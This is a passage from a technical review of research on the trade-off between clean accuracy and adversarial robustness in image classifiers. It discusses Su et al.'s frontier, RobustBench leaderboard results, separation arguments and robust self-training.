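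On a scale of 255 brightness steps, the attack has to change pixels by about 9.6 steps to fool AlexNet and about 2.8 to fool NASNet. Halving the error rate reduces the distortion needed by 2.9 ln 2 × 10⁻², or about 0.02, anywhere on the line, which is more than half of the distortion needed to fool AlexNet.

An obvious worry is that each network faced a different set of images, since Su and colleagues attacked it only on those it classified correctly. A weak network's set would contain more of the easy ones, which might also be harder to attack. They therefore repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks got right. The line became steeper, with 4.3 and 8.5 in place of 2.9 and 6.2, so easier images can't be the explanation. (The same two coefficients appear for a separate run with a different choice of target, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

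Su and colleagues also considered whether the attacks merely swapped one dog breed for another, which they would hardly count as a failure. When the target was the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, attacks on the more accurate frontier networks still needed smaller distortions. In 96.6% of these attacks, the target was more than five steps from the true class in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, and they treat classes that far apart as unrelated. They still suspect that fine distinctions contribute, because a network that has learned to tell similar breeds apart responds to smaller differences between images. This may improve its accuracy but also reduce the size of the perturbation an attacker needs.

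### Six networks on a frontier

Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the set beats them on both accuracy and distortion. A line through such points has to slope downwards, because a network that was both less accurate and less robust than another would not be on the frontier. Even if accuracy and distortion were unrelated, about 3.5 of 18 networks would land on the frontier on average, and they would also appear to show a trade-off. The actual number, six, is higher, but not by a wide margin. The direction of the slope is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. Its steepness and the good logarithmic fit are some evidence, but fitting two coefficients to six points is an undemanding test.

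The networks that Su and colleagues left out of the fit weaken the law considerably. MobileNet-0.50-160 has 59.1% accuracy, close to AlexNet's, so the formula would give it nearly the same distortion, 0.036. Yet it was among the most fragile of the 18 networks, while AlexNet was the most robust. This small network is both less accurate and less robust than most of the others.

Within some families, the pattern reverses. Deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets had slightly larger ℓ∞ distortions than shallower ones. ResNet accuracy also rises with depth, from 75.6% at 50 layers to 77.0% at 101 and 77.8% at 152, so accuracy and robustness increased together in that family. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more for robustness than size does. Members of a family had similar robustness, so the 18 networks are closer to seven independent observations.

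The ℓ2 results also make networks with large inputs look more fragile than they are. The networks take images of different sizes, so Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distortion by the number of pixels. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 length grows only with the square root of that number. NASNet takes images 331 pixels wide and AlexNet 227, so this division exaggerates the difference between them by a factor of about 1.5. That is too little to explain the whole ℓ2 pattern, in which the fitted distortions differ roughly sevenfold.

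Su and colleagues also tested each network's adversarial examples on the other 17. The examples transferred almost perfectly between ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets and among VGG networks. Most worked much less well on other families, and only those made on VGG networks were widely effective. The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one perturbation fools every standard classifier, would suggest broader transfer. However, poor transfer doesn't prove that the networks use different features, because an attack can be tuned too closely to one network.

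The law also can't hold at the highest accuracies. Its formula gives zero distortion at an accuracy of about 88.2%, but Bunzel records a best standard accuracy on ImageNet of 90.2% by 2020 and 91.0% by 2022. At 91.0% the formula gives a distortion of −0.008, which is meaningless. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if it classifies an image correctly by some margin, it always takes a non-zero change to the image to change the network's classification. The 88.2% figure has no special significance, since the other two lines reach zero at 85.2% for ℓ2 distortion and 93.4% for CLEVER. The relationship must flatten somewhere beyond the range of accuracies on which Su and colleagues fitted it.

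Designers who pursued accuracy alone did produce some very accurate and very fragile networks. But the networks differ in architecture, input size and training recipe, and nobody varied the strength of a regulariser while holding the rest constant. The pattern is a correlation across designs, and it can't be used to predict how a little more regularisation would affect a single design.

### Holding the architecture fixed

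Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, removed the largest of these differences by following the same architectures through training. On CIFAR-10, a GoogLeNet had 67.71% clean and 10.64% robust accuracy after one pass through the training set, and 86.61% and 0.08% after fifty. A ResNet took a less direct path:

| Passes through the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
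|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.42% | 10.67% |
| 5 | 82.97% | 14.17% |
| 50 | 86.86% | 1.45% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose at first, but with further training clean accuracy kept rising while robust accuracy fell. Early stopping is a form of regularisation, so the last two rows are a small experiment on regularisation strength. Stopping earlier preserved some robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. On MNIST, however, two of the three networks gained on both measures between one training pass and fifty. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the trade-off is as intrinsic to neural networks as the uncertainty principle is to quantum mechanics. The paper proves an inequality relating how widely a normalised loss function spreads over pixel values to the size of its gradients, and extends it to accuracy and robustness only by analogy.

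*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) covers 55 ImageNet networks, including newer standard ones. For each of 1,000 images, it searches for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which AutoAttack succeeds, then uses the results to plot robust accuracy against the budget. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the measure is closer to robust accuracy than the random-target distortions from 2018.

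The newer results partly support Su and colleagues. As the perturbation budget grows, accuracy falls fastest for some of the more accurate networks, including the recent transformers Swin-B (83.4% clean accuracy), XCiT-L (83.0%) and T2T-24 (82.4%). The plain vision transformer, ViT, is the most robust to larger perturbations, but its clean accuracy is only about 75%. The paper attributes ViT's advantage to a loss that changes more smoothly as the input changes. A gradient penalty aims for the same kind of smoothness, although here it came from the architecture.

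The same benchmark includes several cases in which only the training differs. These do not agree on a direction:

| Change to training | Example of clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, first trained on a larger labelled set | ViT-B, 75.8% to 84.6% | better |
| Swin, first trained on the same larger set | Swin-B, 83.4% to 85.1% | worse |
| ViT, first trained to fill in hidden parts of images | ViT-B, 75.8% to 83.6% | worse, especially at large budgets |
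| ResNet-50, first trained to match altered views of an image | 75.9% to 74.6% | better |

The larger set is ImageNet-21K, with about 14 million images. In the first row, a standard network became much more accurate and also more robust. The paper suggests that ViT has few built-in assumptions about images and so learns fewer misleading features when trained on more of them. This result doesn't fit the fixed trade-off between accuracy and robustness that the 2018 law implies. However, all of these networks remain far less robust than adversarially trained ones.

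### What adversarial training costs

*A Comprehensive Study* also lists clean accuracy for the same architectures with and without adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column below gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, on a sample of 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two in that column could be due to chance.

| Architecture | Clean, standard | Clean, adversarially trained | Loss | Robust, adversarially trained |
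|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 | 46.7% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | 4.2 | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 | 49.7% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 75.8% | 7.4 | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 6.6 | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 7.1 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 6.2 | 60.1% |

Every architecture loses clean accuracy under adversarial training. In each of the four families, the larger network loses less and is also more robust. Among the adversarially trained networks, clean and robust accuracy rise almost in step, the opposite of what Su and colleagues found on their frontier. Whether accurate networks tend to be fragile therefore depends on which networks are compared. Neither correlation proves whether robustness requires giving up accuracy, since better architectures and larger networks help with both.

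ViT-B's small loss may be misleading because its baseline was far below what the architecture can do. The standard version scores 75.8% when trained on ImageNet alone and 84.6% with the larger data set. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* conjectures that adversarial examples act as extra training data for ViT and make up for its weak assumptions. With adversarial training, ViT-B's average score over ten test sets, which include sketches, corrupted pictures and unusual objects, rose from 35.8% to 39.1%, but its score on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell.

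The widest comparison of this kind is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026). It takes the standard accuracies for its 186 robust networks from published sources, and uses a related architecture as a proxy where the exact one had no published figure. CIFAR-100, in the table, is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, including proxies | Mean gap, exact matches only |
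|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 networks) |

The average accuracy gap between robust and standard networks is large on every track, and it is smallest on the ℓ2 track, where the perturbation budget is weakest. The gap is not known to two decimal places, partly because 94 of the 184 networks with a match have only a proxy. For example, the standard WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16, which is deeper and twice as wide (the two numbers give depth and width). A smaller proxy probably understates the accuracy the larger network would reach with standard training, and therefore the gap. For ImageNet, Bunzel also used accuracies from an older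 training recipe where a better one exists, which has the same effect. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, leaving out the proxies shrinks the gap, although the ten exact matches may be an easier group.

The gaps Bunzel reports mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in data, recipe and sometimes architecture. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) uses a cleaner design. It trains each of a range of ImageNet architectures with one procedure, including the same optimiser, batch size and weight decay, and changes only the perturbation budget.

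### The apparent exceptions

Bunzel reports only two networks that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track and by 0.39 on ImageNet. Neither result holds up, though either would have been important to this dispute as a joint gain over standard training at the full benchmark budget.

The ImageNet exception appears to be a network with no defence. Croce and colleagues include an ordinary ResNet-50 for reference as the thirtieth entry in their ImageNet table. Bunzel's mean of 73.12% over 30 networks must include that entry, because the other 29 average 73.01%. Bunzel's baseline for a ResNet-50 works out at 76.13%, and the reference network scores 76.52%, exactly 0.39 points higher. The "gain" is thus the difference between two measurements of standard training. Without this entry, the average ImageNet gap grows slightly, to about 8.8 points.

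The ℓ2 exception compares a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, which scored 95.74%, with the proxy baseline, a smaller WideResNet-40-8 trained without it, which scored 95.34%. The larger network and extra data could explain the difference without any contribution from adversarial training. Bunzel also mentions another WideResNet-70-16 that beats the same proxy by 0.17 points, but the same objection applies. No exact match on the ℓ2 track shows a gain.

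A more instructive comparison uses the closest match, a WideResNet-28-10 trained partly on synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Croce and colleagues list it with 95.16% clean accuracy and 83.68% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their own standard network has the same architecture and scores 94.78% and 0.00%, so the robust network does better on both measures. Bunzel uses a published clean accuracy of 96.0% for the standard WideResNet-28-10, which is 0.84 points higher than the robust network's. Neither baseline was trained on the synthetic images, which might have improved it too.

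Even with perfect baselines, *VanillaBench* could not settle whether mild regularisation helps. Nearly all of its networks come from methods designed for high robust accuracy at the leaderboard's budgets. A network trained at 1/255 would rank near the bottom of a table for 8/255, so researchers have little reason to submit one. The sample therefore lacks the most weakly regularised networks, where a gain in both clean and robust accuracy is most plausible. It does show that strong adversarial training consistently lowers clean accuracy.

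### RobustBench in 2026

The leaderboard had changed little by spring 2026, and Bunzel notes that the newest network on it dates from 2024. The table lists the most robust entry on each track and two methods that people often cite as progress on the trade-off.

| Track | Leader, clean / robust | MeanSparse, robust (first score, then corrected) | MixedNUTS, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 75.28%, then 73.10% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
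| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% / 84.97% | 87.28%, then 84.33% | not listed |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 44.78%, then 42.25% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% / 59.68% | 62.12%, then 58.92% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The leading networks have much higher combined clean and robust accuracy than earlier robust networks. RobustBench lists the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The current leader is 6.5 points higher on clean accuracy and almost 30 points higher on robust accuracy, but it is also much larger, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. All of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries depend on synthetic images, either directly or through a network they build on. *Rethinking RobustBench* warns that these images resemble the test set more closely than the original training images do. Training on only the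 1% of them most similar to the test set could give comparable robustness, so some of this progress may not carry over to new photographs.

MeanSparse adds an operator to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features around their average. Under AutoAttack it seemed to raise robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and it is still the most robust method on every track in Bunzel's figures. A stronger attack adapted to the operator removed the gain. On CIFAR-10, its corrected robust accuracy is 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network it modifies. RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse scores 42.25% and the original network 42.66%. With the corrected scores, MeanSparse slightly lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

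The leaderboard also includes a Swin-L from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which was trained with a penalty on the loss's gradient on ordinary images and no adversarial examples. It has 79.36% clean and 53.82% robust accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.92% and 59.56% for the best adversarially trained Swin-L from *A Comprehensive Study*. Both clean accuracies are well below the 86.3% that a standard Swin-L reaches after training on ImageNet-21K. A gradient penalty strong enough to be competitive on this leaderboard seems to lower clean accuracy, as adversarial training does.

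*MixedNUTS* (2024) combines two trained networks, one accurate and one robust, without further training. It transforms the robust network's output scores before averaging them with the accurate network's. The transformation hardly affects which labels the robust network predicts, but it changes that network's confidence, and so which network determines the final label when their predictions differ. On CIFAR-100, the mixture has almost eight points more clean accuracy than the track's leader and only 0.86 points less robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it and an earlier mixture of the same kind are the only entries on the ℓ∞ track with higher clean accuracy than the leaderboard's standard network.

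The accurate half of the mixture is a large network that had already trained on a much bigger data set, and the CIFAR-10 version has about 500 million weights in all, so this isn't a joint gain from regularisation. But the mixture is itself a classifier, and its clean accuracy is much higher than adversarial training alone has produced at nearly the same robustness. At least part of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose must therefore be due to how researchers train them, not to the photographs.

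## The case that the conflict is not inherent

Two lines of research suggest that the conflict comes from training rather than from the images themselves. Tsipras and colleagues based their proof on a distribution with two overlapping classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in real image data sets and found wide gaps. They concluded that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on such images. Other researchers showed that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy simply because the training set is too small.

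### Classes that lie far apart

A data distribution is *r-separated* if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. An adversary that can move each input by less than r therefore can't move inputs from two classes to the same point.

Yang and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

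| Data set | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All of these distances are more than twice the budget, as separation requires. The ratio is smallest for SVHN, at about three times the budget, and is nearly seven times for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a handful of images, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN. Most were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy pictures. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is only about a third of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, but the distance of 0.180 is also more than eleven times 4/255.

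Their theorem states that any r-separated distribution has a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. The proof constructs one. For each class i, let X⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all inputs that belong to it, and define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, X^{(i)}\big).$$

The classifier picks the class with the smallest fᵢ, which is the nearest class. For an input x of class y, the score f_y is 0, and every other score is at least 2 because the other classes are at least 2r away. If an adversary moves x by less than r, the triangle inequality implies that its distance to any class changes by less than r, so each score changes by less than 1. The score for the true class therefore stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

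The scores also change by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so the function has a small Lipschitz constant near the data. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27 brightness steps, over three times the benchmark's perturbation limit of 8.

### Whether separation answers Tsipras

Yang and colleagues reply that the two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' proof aren't separated. The distance between them is zero because the weak features are normal random variables, which can take any value in either class, and the strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign. They add that the theorem requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the distance between the class means, whereas typical budgets are much smaller than the distances in the table. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

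The first half of this reply is correct, but the measurements can't support the conclusion. Suppose we measured 50,000 examples from the Tsipras distribution in the same way, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Two random examples almost always differ by a lot in at least one of 10,000 noisy features, so the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. By this test, the distribution would look far better separated than CIFAR-10, yet no classifier is both highly accurate and robust on it. An adversary only needs to move an input to a region where the other label is more likely, which can be much closer than any sampled example with that label.

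Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, while their theorem concerns whole distributions. They argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible. This is true, but it is also true of the Tsipras sample. A distance classifier built from that sample, test examples included, would classify all of it correctly under attack and still fail on new data. Yang and colleagues also cite optimal-transport estimates that the lowest possible robust error on standard data sets is zero at typical perturbation budgets, but those estimates rest on the same finite data sets and so have the same weakness. People's ability to recognise perturbed photographs is better evidence, because it isn't limited to a particular sample.

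The proof also gives no method for finding the classifier. It uses the distance to every possible input of a class, a set nobody has. With only the training images, the construction becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is right under attack only if a test image is closer to the training images of its own class than to those of any other class by more than twice the budget. The table gives only distances to other classes, so it can't show whether test images meet this condition.

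Yang and colleagues report an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures are 83.51% and 43.51%. The network is flexible enough to be accurate and robust on nearly all the images it has seen, but this does not carry over to new ones. In their comparison, the methods that produced the smoothest functions also had the widest gaps between training and test accuracy, and dropout narrowed these gaps. These results suggest that test performance is limited by a lack of data or suitable regularisation.

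### Helping with few images and hurting with many

The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training should shrink as the training set grows if the cause is a lack of data, but persist at any size if the conflict lies in the data distribution itself.

Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and trained networks against ℓ2 adversaries of several strengths. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. As they added images, the benefit faded, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the standard ones on clean images. They found similar results with ℓ∞ adversaries.

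They explain the early benefit as data augmentation. A perturbed copy of an image with the same label is an extra training example, and the adversary picks the most confusing copy available. This helps when the network has too few images to learn which small changes don't matter. They argue that with enough images, a standard network learns to use non-robust features that an adversarially trained network has to give up.

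In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a regression problem in which adversarial training lowers accuracy even though the best possible predictor is perfectly robust. Inputs lie on a line, almost all at the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a few slightly to either side. The true function rounds each input to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase. An adversary can move an input a short distance within its step, which never changes the right answer.

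Standard and adversarial training both fit smooth curves with a penalty on curvature. From a small sample, standard training learns a straight line, which is wrong between the whole numbers but right at nearly every input that occurs. Adversarial training has to make the curve flat around each training point and steep in between. With 40 examples, the resulting staircase extrapolates badly to steps missing from the sample. With 25,000 examples, the sample contains every whole number, and adversarial training predicts slightly better than standard training because it also gets the rare in-between inputs right.

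This design rules out several other explanations. The fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Both methods can represent the true function and would find it with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues also chose the best regularisation strength separately for each method and sample size, so the difference doesn't come from poor tuning. However, they put most of the probability on the first five steps to exaggerate the failure.

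Flattening the staircase into a horizontal line reversed the result. The robust function was now also the simple one, and adversarial training gave lower error than standard training because forcing the curve to be flat averaged out noise in the training targets. Without that noise, it neither helped nor hurt. Adversarial training can therefore raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on how complicated the robust solution is compared with the standard one.

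Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images up to the full 50,000, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew. With about 100 images, adversarial training sometimes had a slight advantage, as Tsipras and colleagues had found. On MNIST, adversarial training had lower clean error at small sample sizes, and with more images both methods reached the same small error. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the drop that Tsipras and colleagues saw on the full MNIST set to training that had not converged. With a different random initialisation, clean accuracy at a budget of 0.3 did not fall.

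The MNIST result removes one apparent example of the conflict. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker because the gap was still open at 50,000 images, and Raghunathan and colleagues conclude only by extrapolation that more images would close it. Later networks suggest that the gap is at least slow to close. Even the 2026 leader on RobustBench at 8/255, trained with 300 million synthetic images, has lower clean accuracy than the leaderboard's standard network. This is a rough check, because synthetic images are not equivalent to new photographs and the perturbation budget is larger than in the 2019 experiment.

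### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can also widen the gap between robust and standard models. In their main model, the two classes are equally common and, given the label y, each feature is normally distributed with mean μy and standard deviation σ. The classifier is linear, with each weight between −W and W. The loss is −y⟨w, x⟩, which is lower when the score ⟨w, x⟩ has the same sign as y.

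With a single feature, training depends only on u, the average of yx over the n training examples. Standard training gives the feature full weight in the direction of u. For adversarial training, an attack of size ε costs ε|w|, so the feature is worth using only when |u| exceeds ε. With few examples, u is mostly noise. As n grows, u settles at μ, and the outcome depends on whether μ is larger or smaller than ε. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function and a for √n μ/σ, the difference in clean loss is

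$$g_n = \mu W\Big[2\Phi(a) - \Phi\big(a(1+\epsilon/\mu)\big) - \Phi\big(a(1-\epsilon/\mu)\big)\Big].$$

Chen and colleagues give a gap twice this size because their formula for the robust classifier reverses the weight of a feature that it should drop. Correcting the formula halves the gap but does not change its shape. The table uses the corrected formula with μ = W = 1 and σ = 2. A gap of 1 means that adversarial training has lost everything standard training could learn.

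| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1,600 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

When ε < μ, the gap first widens and then closes as the training set grows. It widens because standard training quickly learns the feature's direction, while adversarial training needs more data before it uses the feature at all. The closer ε is to μ, the more data it needs. When ε > μ, more data only makes adversarial training ignore the feature more reliably, and the gap never closes.

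A companion paper, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), examines whether more data can lower clean accuracy itself, not just widen the difference. It reports that for budgets slightly below μ, clean loss falls, rises and falls again as the training set grows. The theorem behind this result relies on the same faulty formula, and here the error changes the result. With the correct weights, clean loss falls steadily at every budget below μ. Above μ, more data does eventually increase clean loss.

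Two other results in the paper don't depend on the formula. One is a simulation that counts classification errors, with μ = σ = 1. More data lowered clean error at budgets up to about 0.5, raised and then lowered it between 0.7 and 1.0, and kept raising it at larger budgets. The other is the "Manhattan model", which has a simple exact answer. Its inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary height for each column. The default is zero, which separates the two points correctly, and the boundary stays there unless training favours another height.

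If the training set contains the positive point of a column, adversarial training protects that point by lowering the boundary there to μ − ε. As long as ε is below 2μ, the boundary stays above the negative point and clean accuracy remains perfect. Once ε exceeds 2μ, the boundary drops below the negative point and the classifier misclassifies it. Every column in the training set then has one error, while unseen columns have none. Clean error is therefore half the share of columns seen, so it rises towards 50% with more data.

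In this model, more data hurts only when the adversary can move a point past the nearest point of the other class. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between classes in their CIFAR-10 sample is nearly seven times the adversary's budget. This can't prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but if the sample is representative, photographs are far from meeting the condition under which more data hurts.

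The different findings on training-set size are compatible because they concern different budgets and different stages of learning. In the Tsipras distribution, the adversary can make the weak features point to the wrong class, which extra data can't repair, whereas in the staircase the adversary never changes the right answer, and the loss of accuracy disappears with enough data. Both cases occur in the model of Chen and colleagues, where a temporary gap can also grow before it shrinks, so experiments that stop at different training-set sizes could find opposite trends. However, adversarial training never has an advantage in their classification model, so the model can't explain the benefit with very few images. The flattened staircase can explain it, as can one of their regression examples, in which a standard fit to a single data point has infinite expected error but the robust fit has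 finite expected error.

### Why correct extra examples can mislead

The staircase is a rather particular function, but in 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary linear regression without noise, where they could calculate exactly when it happens. The learner has more weights than training examples and selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data.

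Their simplest example has three weights. The one training example, (0, 0, 1), determines the third weight and leaves the first two at zero, though their true values are 1 and 0. Adding the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) shows that the first two weights sum to 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are ½ and ½, so the first weight improves but the second, which was right, becomes wrong.

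Whether the exchange pays off depends on how much each feature varies in the population. With variances λ₁ and λ₂, the expected squared error changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, so the extra example hurts whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. Their general theorem has the same structure:

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

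The left side is the improvement in clean error from adding the extra examples. Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, v is the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly reveal, and w is the part that remains unknown. The first term is never negative and measures the benefit of learning v. The second is negative when learning v removes an error that was offsetting the error from w. Extra examples never increase clean error if all features have the same variance and are uncorrelated, or if there are enough examples to determine every weight.

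The regulariser causes the trade-off here. Favouring small weights works poorly when an error in one weight does ten times as much harm as an error in another. A better-chosen regulariser could therefore remove the trade-off without any change to the data distribution.

### Robust self-training

Raghunathan and colleagues found such a regulariser in a method that already existed. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is one of several papers from that year to propose robust self-training, which uses images without labels:

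1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a much larger set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

The standard network's labels are mostly right, so they keep the new network's predictions close to the standard network's across the whole range of images. In the linear problem, with unlimited unlabelled data, the method picks the robust weights whose predictions differ least from those of the standard solution. In the example above, those weights are 10/11 and 1/11 instead of ½ and ½. The error drops to 0.09, compared with 1 for standard training.

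Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this setting robust self-training never has higher clean error than standard training, and that its robust error equals its clean error. This is because the set of robust weights that fit the data contains the true weights, and moving from the standard solution to the nearest point of that set can only bring it closer to them. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, robust self-training measures distance here in the same way as the clean error.

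For CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The table gives accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Method | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
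| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training greatly improves both clean and robust accuracy over the two adversarial baselines, but its best clean accuracy is still 3.4 points below that of the standard network, and 4.6 points below that of the standard network with the same extra images. The theorem's result therefore doesn't extend to these networks at this budget, although unlabelled images recover over half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. The labels from the standard network also matter. A variant that used the unlabelled images only to encourage consistent predictions, without those labels, had 83.2% clean accuracy, lower than plain TRADES.

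At small budgets, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than standard training for every size of labelled training set tested. This is closer to the disputed joint gain in robustness and accuracy, but the standard network was trained without unlabelled images. Those images alone raise a standard network's accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the fair baseline is standard self-training.

They also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts of the image. Even plain adversarial training, using the worst of ten random transformations, beat the standard network on both measures. Accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% on clean images and from 0.2% to 73.9% under attack. The clean gain amounts to 40 test images, so it may not be reliable, but the usual loss of clean accuracy did not appear. Photographs naturally vary in angle and position, so a network that ignores such changes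 should do better on new photographs. It is much less obvious that ignoring changes of a few brightness steps in every pixel would also help.

### Theory from 2026

Kumano recently proved that the loss of clean accuracy on mixtures of Gaussian classes can persist even with unlimited data, so more data doesn't always remove the conflict. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes separated classes, because Gaussian classes overlap. But it does show how much the theorem's conclusion depends on that assumption.

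Morris and colleagues are more optimistic, following Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy, so that robust classifiers lose accuracy because they are not flexible enough. However, their guarantee that the robust boundary stays near the most accurate one assumes that inputs occur everywhere, including between the classes, so it does not apply when the classes are separated.

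The earlier work they build on, which bears more directly on mild regularisation, showed that adversarial training is equivalent to standard training plus a penalty related to the length of the decision boundary. If several classifiers tie for the highest clean accuracy, adversarial training approaches the one with the shortest boundary as the budget shrinks. A very small budget therefore breaks the tie with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

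For real networks, the choice of training images may matter as well as their number. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that networks found hardest with the 10,000 they found easiest. Late in adversarial training, after the learning rate was cut, the network began to fit the hard images. As it did so, its robust accuracy on test images began to fall rapidly, while its accuracy on the easy images stayed the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network was memorising the hard images without learning anything that applied to new ones. Removing the hard images from the later part of training improved robust accuracy.

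Their explanation is that an attack makes hard images harder while leaving easy ones almost unchanged. In a logistic classifier, how strongly an example pulls on the weights depends on its distance from the decision boundary. An attack of size 0.5 raises the factor that scales this pull from 0.38 to 0.50 for an example at a distance of 0.5, but only from 0.007 to 0.011 for one at a distance of 5. Lee and colleagues trained networks at attack budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps and found that both the memorisation and the late fall in test accuracy worsened as the budget grew. A weak adversary should therefore cause much less of this damage than one at the benchmark budget.

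## The case that a mild gradient penalty improves both

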